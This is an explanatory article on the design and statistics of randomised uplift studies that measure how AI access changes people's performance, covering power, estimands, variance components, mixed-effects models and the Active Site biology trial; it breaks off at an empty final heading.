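# Getting replicable results from evaluations of people working with AI models

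## What these evaluations measure and what it means for a result to replicate

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task, relative to a comparison group. Biosecurity researchers run these studies to find out whether a chatbot helps novices do laboratory work they could not otherwise manage. Security researchers use them to study hacking, and economists use them to study programming and office work. AI companies and governments draw on the results when they decide what safeguards a new model needs, so it matters whether a second team would find the same thing. It is hard to be sure of this because people differ in skill, learn during the study, know whether they have the chatbot, and use it in different ways.

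Most AI evaluations don't involve people working with the model. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, and repeating one with another model costs little more than the computing. A high score shows what the model can produce, but not whether people do better work with its help. Sometimes they don't. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), novices given models of a kind that outscores experts on biology benchmarks completed a laboratory workflow no more often than novices who had only the internet.

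Researchers can also use the two methods together. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) pairs CORE-Bench, a benchmark of whether AI agents can re-run the code behind published papers, with a small randomised study of people doing the same kind of work with and without an agent. With the agent, people finished sooner and recovered better when they got stuck. But the study had only five participants, all coauthors of the paper. The 20 papers they worked on had no answer key, so the study could show that people worked faster with the agent, but not that their work was more correct.

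### A two-arm study, worked through

In a hypothetical study, 200 computer-science students with no security training get four hours to find a flaw that researchers have planted in a practice web server. A random number generator assigns 100 of them to an "internet only" arm (group) and 100 to an "internet plus AI" arm. Random assignment prevents students' traits, such as talent or enthusiasm for AI, from influencing who gets the chatbot. The arms will still differ somewhat by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large such differences tend to be.

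The treatment effect is the difference between how people do with AI access and how the same people would have done without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, so researchers estimate the average effect by comparing the two arms of the study. If 20 of 100 students succeed with only the internet and 30 of another 100 succeed with the AI, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. The term "treatment effect" leaves open whether the AI helps or harms, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper that sets out 33 guidelines for such studies, prefers it to "uplift". Researchers often report the same result as a risk ratio, which is the success rate with the AI divided by the rate without it. Here that is 30% over 20%, or 1.5, where 1 would mean no difference.

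The ratio of 1.5 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.92 to 2.46, so the AI may have more than doubled the success rate, or it may have had no effect. If researchers repeated the whole study many times and computed such an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio.

The problem is low power, which is the probability that a study of a given size detects an effect of a given size if it exists. By convention, researchers count an effect as detected when the result is statistically significant, meaning that if there were no real effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the true success rates are 20% and 30%, a study with 100 people in each arm has a power of about 37%. Reaching the usual target of 80% would take roughly 290 people per arm. For novel claims about AI, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled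 Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%, which would lower the power of this hypothetical 100-per-arm study to about 12%.

Some participants also don't follow the protocol. Suppose 25 students in the AI arm never open the chatbot, and none of them finds the flaw. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone as randomly assigned, whether or not they followed the protocol, and gives 30% against 20% as before. A per-protocol analysis compares only those who followed it, which gives 30 successes among the remaining 75 students, or 40%, against 20%. The estimated effect doubles even though the chatbot is no better. The 25 excluded students may have been barely trying, and similar students remain in the internet-only arm because nobody can identify them. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) warns that per-protocol results may be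 severely biased, because the people left in each group may no longer be alike.

Intention-to-treat analysis estimates the effect of offering people the AI, but a reader may care about the effect of using it. To estimate that, it is sounder to divide the 10-point difference by 0.75, the share of the AI arm who used the chatbot, than to discard the people who didn't use it. This gives an estimate of about 13 points, known as the complier average causal effect. The estimate is valid only if an unopened chatbot changes nobody's result and nobody in the internet-only arm used one.

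### Same data, other analyses, new data

Researchers have used "replicate" and "reproduce" for several different checks, sometimes swapping the two words. The definitions in the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) pull them apart:

- **Reproducibility:** the same data and the same analysis give the same numbers.
- **Robustness:** the same data give the same conclusion under other reasonable analyses.
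- **Replicability:** new data collected on the same question give the same finding.

A result can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose an outsider downloads the invented study's data and code and gets a risk ratio of 1.5 again, so the result is reproducible. Another analyst notices that, by chance, more students in the AI arm had worked as programmers, adjusts for it, and gets 1.1, so the result is not robust. Or suppose the original team loses its code and nobody can recover the 1.5 from the raw files, but a new study with 600 students also finds 1.5. Then the finding has replicated even though the original result is not reproducible.

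*Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports results from SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers tested claims from social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. Of 143 papers tested for reproducibility, 74% reproduced at least approximately and 54% precisely. To test robustness, at least five analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers; 74% of the reanalyses led to the original conclusion, but only 34% came close to the original number. With new data, 49% of 164 papers replicated. Doing well on one check was only weakly related to doing well on another. These papers predate today's chatbots, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to uplift studies, though uplift studies similarly recruit volunteers, measure behaviour and leave a good deal of freedom in the analysis.

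Researchers who repeat a study with new data still have to decide what counts as "the same finding". Tyner, Abatayo, Errington and colleagues (2026) applied thirteen criteria in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the SCORE paper on new data, and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The typical effect also shrank, from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the new ones. The team expected some of that shrinkage because it had selected only positive results to replicate, and chance usually contributes to results that stand out.

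The 49% figure uses the most common criterion for replication, a significant result with the same pattern as the original. That criterion works poorly for small uplift studies. If two exact copies of the invented study were run, each with 37% power, there would be a 47% chance that only one of them found a significant result, even though the AI helped equally in both. Comparing the two estimates, with their confidence intervals, is a fairer test than comparing whether each result was significant.

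### When a second study answers a different question

A second study can replicate the first only if it addresses the same question. This is difficult when people work with a model, because researchers are testing a specific combination of people, model version, interface, task, comparison condition, and date.

The choice of comparison condition can by itself reverse a result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. For 171 results, the experimenters had also tested the AI alone, and the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. Some of the difference between these findings may come from the narrower set of experiments, but the findings are compatible because they use different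 baselines. A team that adds an "AI only" arm and reports that collaboration hurts has therefore not refuted a team that compared people with and without AI. Results also varied widely within each comparison, and Vaccaro and colleagues attribute about 93% of the variation to real differences between experiments rather than chance.

The people in an evaluation can also change. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters worked with and without AI assistance in several waves. Between waves, the accuracy of unassisted raters rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the kind of assistance that had worked best earlier no longer made a significant difference. A researcher who had run only the later wave might have reported a failed replication, even though the earlier result could have been correct for less practised raters.

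Clinical trialists deal with this by defining an estimand, the exact quantity a study tries to estimate. Under the FDA guidance, researchers specify the treatment and its alternative, the population, the outcome for each person, and the summary used to compare the arms before the trial. They also decide how to handle "intercurrent events", which happen after the treatment starts and change what a measurement means. In an uplift study, for example, someone in the comparison group might open a chatbot on their phone. The researchers can use that person's result as it stands, which estimates the effect of offering this AI when people can also use others, or they can try to estimate how the person would have done without the phone. Both quantities are sensible, but they can differ a lot. According to the guidance, comparing trials without saying which quantity each one estimated could be misleading.

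*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* turns much of this into a sentence template for claims. Slightly reworded, it goes:

> In [population and task], assigning people to [form of AI access] changed [human outcome] by an estimated [effect size and confidence interval] compared with [comparison condition] over [study period]. Claims beyond [scope] need more evidence.

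Applied to the invented study:

> Computer-science students without security training spent one four-hour session looking for a single planted flaw in a practice web server. Some were assigned to use the internet alone, and others the internet plus a chatbot (one model version, fixed in March 2026, in its standard chat window). Assignment to the chatbot group raised the success rate by an estimated 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 22). Claims about trained attackers, other tasks, later models or longer practice need more evidence.

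A sentence written from this template is clumsy and much less exciting than "AI makes novices 50% better at hacking", but a claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes beyond the evidence. The template has no separate slot for the interface, so the writer has to describe it along with the AI access.

A second team can also check its plans against the filled-in sentence. If it recruits new students from the same population and keeps everything else the same, it is attempting a replication. If it uses a model released a year later and finds a risk ratio of 3, that result is about the newer model, and the original estimate may still be right for the older one.

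### What practitioners report

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how uplift studies work in practice. The team, led from the research organisation RAND, approached 53 people and, in July and August 2025, interviewed 16 who had run or were running uplift studies of language models. Seven worked at independent research institutions, six at universities, and one each at a government body, an AI company and another kind of organisation. Almost all were based in the United States. Because only one worked at an AI company, the interviews probably reveal little about how AI developers run their own internal studies.

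The conversations covered 16 studies, all but one randomised. Six dealt with biology or biological risk, and seven looked at least partly at worst-case misuse. Samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. A two-arm study of the median size would have about 23% power to detect the ten-point effect in the invented example. The researchers expected never to publish three of the studies, for security or commercial reasons, and outsiders can hardly replicate those.

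Paskov and colleagues drew nine challenges from the interviews and rated how specific each is to language models. "Native" means that properties of language models cause the problem and earlier trials offer little or no precedent. "Transformed" means that precedents exist but the standard remedies fall short. "Intensified" means that the standard remedies still mostly work, but language models make the problem more frequent or more severe.

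| Challenge | What goes wrong | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Tasks cover only some of the routes to an outcome and may be unrealistic | Intensified |
| Control conditions | AI is already part of everyday tools, so a realistic comparison is hard to define | Transformed |
| Recruitment | Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, and specialists are expensive | Intensified |
| AI literacy | Participants differ in how well they use AI, and that skill keeps changing | Transformed |
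| Intervention fidelity | The provider alters the model or its filters during the study | Native |
| Interference | Comparison-group participants use AI anyway or pick up tips from those who have it | Transformed |
| Expectancy effects | Participants know they have the AI, and their beliefs about it affect how they do | Transformed |
| Documentation | Secrecy and a lack of settled standards keep methods out of reports | Intensified |
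| Interpretation | Readers stretch a result for one model at one date to later models and users | Intensified |

These ratings are the research team's own judgement, not a tally of the interviewees' views. The one "native" rating is debatable because CONSORT-AI, a 2020 reporting checklist for clinical trials of AI, already covers software versions and updates. But it does seem new that researchers can see or control so little. One interviewee preparing a cybersecurity study found that a model had begun refusing far more requests, though its name had not changed, and the team could no longer access the earlier version.

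A team can't resolve a doubt about a newer model by rerunning the study overnight, as it could with a benchmark. One interviewee pointed out that the team would have to recruit new participants. Bringing back the original participants would not resolve the doubt either. Another interviewee expected the same group to perform differently six months later, simply because they would be more used to language models.

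## How differences between people and tasks set the size a trial needs

Recruiting people is usually the expensive part of an uplift study, so a team has to decide beforehand how many it needs. The number depends on how much the scores vary and why. Statisticians split the total variation into variance components, each due to one source, such as people, tasks or chance. Adding participants reduces the uncertainty from only some of these components.

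### The parts of a score

In another invented study, researchers randomly assign 150 computer-science students to two arms of 75, one with a chatbot and one without. Every student tries to break into the same five practice servers and gets a score from 0 to 100 on each, depending on how far they get. Each score is a sum of seven parts:

| Part | Meaning | One student, one server |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | Average score without the AI | 40 |
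| AI effect | Average gain from the AI | +10 |
| Person | How much better this student is than the average student | +15 |
| Task | How much easier this server is than the average server | −20 |
| Person-by-AI | How much more than average this student gains from the AI | −5 |
| Task-by-AI | How much more than average the AI helps on this server | +8 |
| Residual | Everything else, such as luck, tiredness or having seen this flaw before | −12 |

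This student scores 36. The score of a student without the chatbot has no AI effect, person-by-AI part or task-by-AI part. The researchers see only the 36, but from many scores they can estimate how much some of the parts vary. The variance of the person part is σ²(person), and its square root is the standard deviation (SD), which is in points. If the person SD is 20, about two thirds of students are within 20 points of the average student.

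### More people or more tasks

Each student's average over *m* tasks has a variance of σ²(person) + σ²(residual)/*m*. Extra tasks average out the luck but not the student's ability. Averaging over *n* students divides the whole sum by *n*, and subtracting one arm's average from the other's doubles it, because both averages are uncertain. With separate arms, the variance of the estimated AI effect is therefore:

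> 2σ²(person)/*n* + 2σ²(residual)/(*nm*)

If the person SD is 20 and the residual SD is 30, then with 75 students per arm and five servers, the first term is 10.7 and the second is 4.8. The standard error is the square root of their sum, 3.9 points, which is how far the estimate typically is from the truth. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. A study has 80% power to detect an effect of about 2.8 standard errors, so this one could reliably detect a gain of 11 points but not one of 5.

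Doubling the tasks to ten lowers the standard error to 3.6, while doubling the people instead lowers it to 2.8 with the same number of attempts on servers. Even unlimited tasks would lower it only to 3.3, because most of the uncertainty comes from which students happened to be assigned to which arm.

In a paired design, each of *N* people works both with and without the AI, on *m* tasks in each condition. The researchers subtract each person's average without the AI from their average with it, so that person's general ability cancels out. The differences still vary because people benefit unequally and because of the residual:

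> σ²(person-by-AI)/*N* + 2σ²(residual)/(*Nm*)

With a person-by-AI SD of 10, 75 students doing five servers in each condition give a standard error of 2.5. That is lower than with 300 students in separate arms, though each student works twice as long. In this design, doubling the tasks reduces the standard error to 1.9, nearly as much as doubling the students, which reduces it to 1.8. But students who have already broken into a server can't attempt it afresh in the other condition, so the team needs ten servers, and half the students must use the AI on the servers that the other half attempt without it. Practice and habits from the first condition can also affect the second, which is why many teams use separate arms even though they are less efficient.

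Both formulas assume equal groups, no missing scores, people who work independently, and no carryover from one condition to the next. They also assume that the parts add up, which is wrong near the top of the scale, where a student on 95 can't gain 10 points. In the separate-arms formula, σ²(person) is the spread between people within an arm and is assumed equal in both arms. In the AI arm, this spread includes differences in how much people benefit, because nobody in that arm has a score without the AI to compare with. Both formulas leave out the task-by-AI part, so they only cover uncertainty about the AI's effect on the particular servers in the study.

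### Five tasks are also a small sample

A team usually wants to know how much the AI helps on servers in general. Suppose its benefit varies from server to server with an SD of 10 points around an average of 10. Then the AI helps by 0 to 20 points on about two thirds of servers and does harm on roughly one in six. If the team happens to pick five servers on which the AI does well, it will overestimate the benefit, and every participant's data will contain the same error.

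When everyone attempts the same *m* tasks, this adds σ²(task-by-AI)/*m* to the variance. Here that is 100/5 = 20, more than the other two terms combined, and it raises the standard error from 3.9 to 6.0. Adding people doesn't reduce this term, so even with a million students the standard error would still be 4.5.

| Design (separate arms) | Standard error for these servers only | Standard error for servers in general |
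|---|---|---|
| 150 people, 5 tasks | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 300 people, 5 tasks | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| 150 people, 10 tasks | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Unlimited people, 5 tasks | 0 | 4.5 |
| 150 people, 5 tasks each from a pool of 25 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

For a conclusion about servers in general, doubling the tasks is better than doubling the people, which is the opposite of the advice from the simpler formula. The design in the last row is better still, and takes no more of the participants' time. The researchers write 25 servers, divide the students into five blocks of 30, and give each block its own five servers. Both arms within a block attempt the same servers, so differences in difficulty still cancel out. The researchers have to write 20 more servers for this design. Adding that many tasks may be easy for simple hacking exercises and impossible for week-long laboratory procedures.

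In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) extend their 2014 power analysis, giving formulas of this kind for every common arrangement of people, tasks and conditions. Their central result is that power often has a ceiling below 100%. In the invented study, a team with five servers has at most about a 40% chance of detecting an average gain of 10 points, however many students it recruits. It would need ten servers to reach 80%, even with unlimited students. Power is lower than the standard errors suggest because five servers also give a poor estimate of how much the benefit varies between servers, and the test has to allow for that.

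Maximum power can be even lower if the two conditions use different tasks, because differences in difficulty no longer cancel out. Judd and colleagues consider an effect of half a standard deviation, which psychologists call medium. If a study has eight tasks in all, and differences between tasks make up 30% of the total variance, their formula gives a maximum power of about 19%. If it has 32 tasks, and those differences make up 10% of the variance, the maximum is about 99%.

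They also suggest enlarging whichever sample is smaller if people and tasks vary about equally. In a study with 300 people and ten tasks, adding ten tasks helps far more than adding ten people. They add that choosing similar people or similar tasks also raises power, but limits the conclusion to people or tasks like those. They code the two conditions as +1 and −1, so the person-by-AI and task-by-AI variances in their online power calculator are a quarter of the ones here.

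### Fixed and random tasks

Analysts call a factor fixed if they draw conclusions only about the people or tasks they studied, and random if they treat those as a sample from a larger population. Without thinking about it, most researchers treat participants as random, and they often treat tasks as fixed but write their conclusions as if the tasks had been random.

Herbert Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, criticized language researchers for drawing conclusions about whole classes of words, such as nouns and verbs, from the particular words they had tested. They typically tested whether a difference between two kinds of words would hold for new participants, but not whether it would hold for new words. As Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) describe the argument in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, words have idiosyncrasies just as people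 do, and an analysis has to account for both. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* gives the example of two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper, one about the response to "chair", "house" and "tree" as against "run", "pay" and "speak", and the other about nouns and verbs. Only the second would interest many readers, but an analysis that ignores variation between words supports only the first.

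The mistake produces false positives. Suppose the AI in the invented study has no average effect across servers, but helps on some and hurts on others, with an SD of 10. A team that ignores this variation will report a standard error of 3.9 when the real one is 6.0, and will find a "significant" effect about 20% of the time instead of 5%. With 300 students the rate rises to 30%, and with 1,500 it reaches 60%. A larger study is more likely to produce a false positive because it measures the effect on its particular five servers more precisely. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated language experiments and found that the false-positive rate could be at least ten times the intended one in extreme cases.

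A similar mistake is to treat each score as if it came from a different person. Barr and colleagues imagine a pet-food company that compares two recipes over 28 days, recording 56 meals from only seven cats. A test that treats the meals as unrelated overstates how much the company has learned about cats in general. In the server study, treating the 750 scores as 750 independent people would give a standard error of 2.6 instead of 3.9, even before allowing for differences between tasks.

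The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the average AI effect together with the variance components. In the statistics language R, the model for the server study is `score ~ ai + (1 | person) + (ai | task)`. The term `(1 | person)` lets students differ in ability. The term `(ai | task)` lets servers differ both in difficulty and in how much the AI helps. In a paired study, the analyst would replace `(1 | person)` with `(ai | person)`, because each person has scores in both conditions. Analysts often leave out these differences in benefit as a shortcut, but Barr and colleagues found in simulations that doing so can make false positives far too frequent.

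A mixed-effects model can't make up for a shortage of tasks. With five servers, its estimate of how much the AI's benefit varies between servers will be poor, and may be zero when the true value is large. The model also treats the tasks as a random sample, whereas researchers usually choose tasks that are safe, convenient and easy to score. If the AI's benefit is different on harder or messier tasks, the real uncertainty is greater than the model's estimate of it.

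It can be right to treat tasks as fixed. If a government only wants to know whether a chatbot helps novices complete one particular laboratory procedure, the results don't need to generalise to other tasks. Researchers can also treat people as fixed if, for example, a company only cares how its own security team performs. They then need to limit their conclusions to that procedure or team.

If a second team recruits new students but reuses the same five servers, it will reproduce any luck in the choice of servers, so agreement between the two studies is weak evidence about servers in general. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new but comparable tasks, and often more of them, just as it uses new people. This is a tougher test, because the difference between the two teams' estimates would have an SD of 8.4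 points with five new servers, compared with 5.6 with the same five. Two sound studies using different servers could easily disagree by 10 points.

A whole experiment can also give unusual results, because all its participants share the same instructions, interface and laboratory. In their pooled analysis of human-AI experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues therefore use a three-level model that separates chance error in each result, differences between results from the same experiment, and differences between experiments. A team that runs only one experiment cannot estimate the differences between experiments from its own data.

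### Readers and cases in radiology

Radiologists have dealt with these problems for decades. They use multi-reader multi-case studies to compare two kinds of scan, or the same scan with and without a new tool. In these studies, several radiologists (the readers) interpret scans from many patients (the cases). According to *G4 & the balanced metric family*, the US Food and Drug Administration often recommends this design for validating new technology. In an uplift study, participants correspond to readers and tasks to cases.

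The usual outcome is the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen patient with the disease as more suspicious than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. The AUC summarises all of a reader's cases in one number, so there are no scores for individual cases from which to estimate a case component directly.

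Two methods avoid this problem. The Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method recalculates each reader's AUC with one patient left out at a time and uses the changes as scores for individual patients. An ordinary analysis of variance can then handle readers and patients together. The Obuchowski-Rockette method models each AUC directly, as a mean plus effects for the type of scan, the reader, their combination, and error. It allows the errors to be correlated, because readers who see the same unusual patients tend to make similar errors. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) treats the first method as a special case of the second.

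Treating readers or patients as fixed rather than random lets a trial use fewer patients, but its conclusions then cover only the readers or patients it studied. The size of this effect can be estimated using data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan from 114 patients. Based on these data, a new study with five readers would need 213 patients to have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05 in AUC if its conclusions are to cover both new readers and new patients. It would need 166 if they only have to cover new readers, and 126, about 40% fewer than 213, if they only have to cover new patients.

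Having too few readers also puts a ceiling on power, however many patients a study includes. With six readers, 170 patients are enough, but with three, not even 2,000 would be. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any conclusion about readers in general, and a fixed-reader analysis for studies with fewer. They also criticize papers for often failing to state which populations their conclusions cover.

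Pairing, in which every reader interprets both kinds of scan, also reduces the size a study needs. With pairing, eight readers and 134 patients are enough, for 2,144 readings in total. If each reader interprets only one kind, the study needs 20 readers and 2,700 readings for about the same number of patients. A radiologist can look at the same patient again after a few weeks with little memory of the first reading. Pairing is harder when the task is to find a flaw in a server, because someone who has already found the flaw can't easily start afresh.

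Uplift researchers can borrow the methods, but they are usually short of tasks rather than participants. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* gives 4 to 10 readers as typical, with 25 to 100 patients who have the disease and 25 to 100 who don't. Scans are plentiful and radiologists' time is expensive. In a laboratory trial, a single task can take days, so a team may have dozens of participants and only one or two tasks. The team should worry about the number of tasks as much as radiology researchers worry about the number of readers.

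### The model's own randomness

Radiology has no close equivalent for one further component. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two students who type the same question can get different answers, one more useful than the other. In the AI arm, the residual therefore has a human part and a part that comes from the model's run-to-run randomness:

> σ²(residual) = σ²(human) + σ²(run)

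One score per person per task isn't enough to tell these apart. Researchers generally need to repeat one thing while holding the rest constant. Hillis and Schartz note that measuring a radiologist's inconsistency properly requires the radiologist to read each case twice, with a gap long enough to forget the first reading. People seldom forget how they solved a task, but researchers can easily rerun the model's part.

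Researchers could write one question for each server, send it to the same model version ten times in fresh conversations, and save the ten answers. They would then give each answer to several randomly chosen students. The scores of students given the same answer differ only because of the human part, which includes differences in ability, so the spread of those scores estimates that part. If the average scores for the ten answers differ by more than this spread would produce, the excess estimates σ²(run). Without recruiting new participants, researchers could instead resend questions saved from a finished study and grade the answers. This would show how much the quality of the answers varies, but not how much the students' scores would have varied.

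Both versions work only for a single question and answer. In a longer conversation, a person's second message depends on the model's first reply, so nobody can rerun the model while keeping the person's messages the same.

The model's randomness matters much more when students share its answers. Suppose it has an SD of 15 points, which would be a quarter of the residual variance. If every student holds their own conversation, the AI arm contains 375 separate draws, and removing the randomness would only lower the standard error from 3.93 to 3.86. If researchers instead generate one answer per server and show it to everyone, the study has just five draws, and a poor answer lowers the scores of every student who reads it. This adds 225/5, or 45, to the variance of the estimate, which is more than people, tasks and the rest of the residual combined. Extra participants wouldn't reduce the 45,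 but generating ten answers per server and spreading them among the students would cut it to 4.5.

### Where the planning numbers come from

All these calculations need variance components, which are unknown before the trial but can be estimated from a pilot. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), a study of when people change their minds after reading an AI's response, fitted a mixed-effects model to data from 57 pilot participants. It then used the estimated components to simulate studies of 100 to 500 people, and found that 300 gave more than 80% power. Simulation is more flexible than the formulas above, since it can handle yes-or-no outcomes and missing data. But its results are only as reliable as the pilot's estimates, and even in a simple case, a variance estimated from 57 people has a standard error of nearly a fifth of its value.

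*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested whether research guidelines written by a language model helped people answer 48 multiple-choice questions. In its simulation, a t-test with 106 participants had 90% power to detect an improvement of four correct answers. A t-test on people's total scores treats the questions as fixed, so in principle it only supports a conclusion about those 48. Having so many questions limits this problem, because even if the benefit varied between questions with an SD of 10 percentage points, the power for questions in general would still be about 80%.

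For teams with no pilot, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At its stricter significance threshold of 0.5%, this takes roughly 170 to 300 people per arm for 80% power, or at least three times the size of the median study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues. The size of a standard deviation also depends on how many tasks each score averages, so two teams could find the same gain in points but appear to disagree when they report it in standard deviations. In the server study, a gain of 10 points is 0.28 standard deviations of the scores on single servers but 0.42 standard deviations of the students' five-server averages.

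The guidelines also warn that testing whether the AI helps one group more than another takes about four times as many people as testing for an average effect of the same size. If a team splits its sample into halves, the estimated effect in each half has twice the variance of the full-sample estimate, and the difference between the two estimates has four times the variance. A study that can just detect an average gain of 11 points could only detect a gap of at least about 22 points between novices and experienced programmers.

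*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) argues that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation. In the study, ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience tried to insert a gene into bacteria and get them to produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 and the internet completed the procedure, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If the AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. Instead of hypothesis testing, the paper recommends observing participants in detail and dividing the procedure into segments that each participant can attempt even after failing an earlier one.

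A study of ten people can reliably detect only large gains, but variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them rather than give up on testing. Measuring each person on several segments of a task shows where novices get stuck and reduces the residual variation, but it doesn't reduce the variation between people. With five people per arm and a standard deviation of 20 points between people, the standard error would be at least 12.6 points however many segments the researchers measured, and the study would have 80% power only for gains of about 35 points or more.

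## Choosing the outcome and fixing the analysis in advance

A team has to choose what counts as success. If almost nobody succeeds, or almost everybody does, even a careful trial may show little about whether the AI helped. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had this problem. It is useful to study because the team registered its plans beforehand and published detailed results for every task.

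### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and the other 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including two released during the trial.

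Participants worked alone on five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The team set the goals and supplied the equipment, but participants had to work out the methods themselves. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, and assessors judged the samples without knowing which arm each came from.

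The primary outcome is the one result a team names in advance as the test of its main question. In this study, it was completing all three "core" tasks (cells, DNA and virus), which together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The analysis was intention-to-treat, so it included people who dropped out.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet plus AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) | p |
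|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Handling liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

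The p-values are one-sided. Each is the probability, if the AI made no difference, of a result at least this favourable to the AI.

The primary result depends on very few people. In the AI arm, 12 people assembled the DNA and 14 produced the virus, but only 4 did both. In the internet-only arm, 14 assembled the DNA, 9 produced the virus, and 5 did both. If two more people in the AI arm had done both, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

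The strongest result for a single task was in growing cells. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with the AI and 62.5% without it (p = 0.025). This per-protocol analysis could be biased if the AI affected who kept coming, but the exclusions look similar in both arms. The team left out 12 people from one arm and 13 from the other, and two of those excluded from each arm had succeeded. The estimated gain is 17 percentage points among the 128 and 14 among all participants, so the two analyses agree more closely than you would expect from their p-values.

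### Why the trial was underpowered

The team had planned for far more successes. It assumed from pilot simulations that 18.8% of the internet-only arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. Detecting that difference with 90% power takes about 75 people per arm. It also assumed that the internet-only arm would have success rates of 53% for growing cells, 58.5% for assembling DNA and 42% for producing the virus. The cell estimate was close, but the actual rates for DNA and virus were 18% and 12%.

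Outside experts were too optimistic as well. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The last column below shows roughly how often a trial of this size would reach significance if each pair of median predictions were right, using the one-sided test the team had planned.

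| Source of the prediction | Internet only | Internet plus AI | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial team, when planning | 18.8% | 40.4% | 91% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 76% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 45% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 36% |

The virologists predicted many more successes than the superforecasters did, but they expected the AI to help less in relative terms, so the trial would have had even less power if they had been right. Active Site only contacted the forecasting team in August 2025, the trial's last month, which was too late for the predictions to change the trial's size. A similar survey during planning would have been an inexpensive way to learn that the trial might have too little power.

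After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its power using the actual success rate in the internet-only arm, which was 6.6%. An odds ratio of 2 would mean that the AI doubled the odds of success (the number of successes per failure), raising the success rate to about 12.4%. The trial had about 36% power to detect an effect of that size, and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3.

Power calculated after a trial is useless if the analyst uses the effect that the trial found, because it only restates the p-value. The team avoided this by using hypothetical effects and taking just the internet-only group's success rate from the data. The 36% power estimate is, if anything, too high, because the final analysis used Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative with small counts. A direct calculation for that test gives about 24%.

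The results of two identical trials with 36% power would often seem to conflict, like those of the two copies of the invented hacking study. If the true odds ratio is 2, both trials reach significance 13% of the time (0.36 × 0.36), and exactly one does 46% of the time (2 × 0.36 × 0.64).

| Power of each trial | Both significant | Only one significant | Neither significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, as planned | 81% | 18% | 1% |
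| 36%, as recalculated | 13% | 46% | 41% |

Even if the two trials agreed, they would usually agree on finding nothing, although the AI had nearly doubled the success rate.

A significant result would probably have been misleading too, because it would have overstated the effect. With five successes in the internet-only arm, the AI arm would have needed at least 13 to reach significance. That is a risk ratio of 2.6, while the true ratio in this scenario is 1.9. A later team that used the overestimate to plan its own trial would recruit too few people.

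### What size of effect matters

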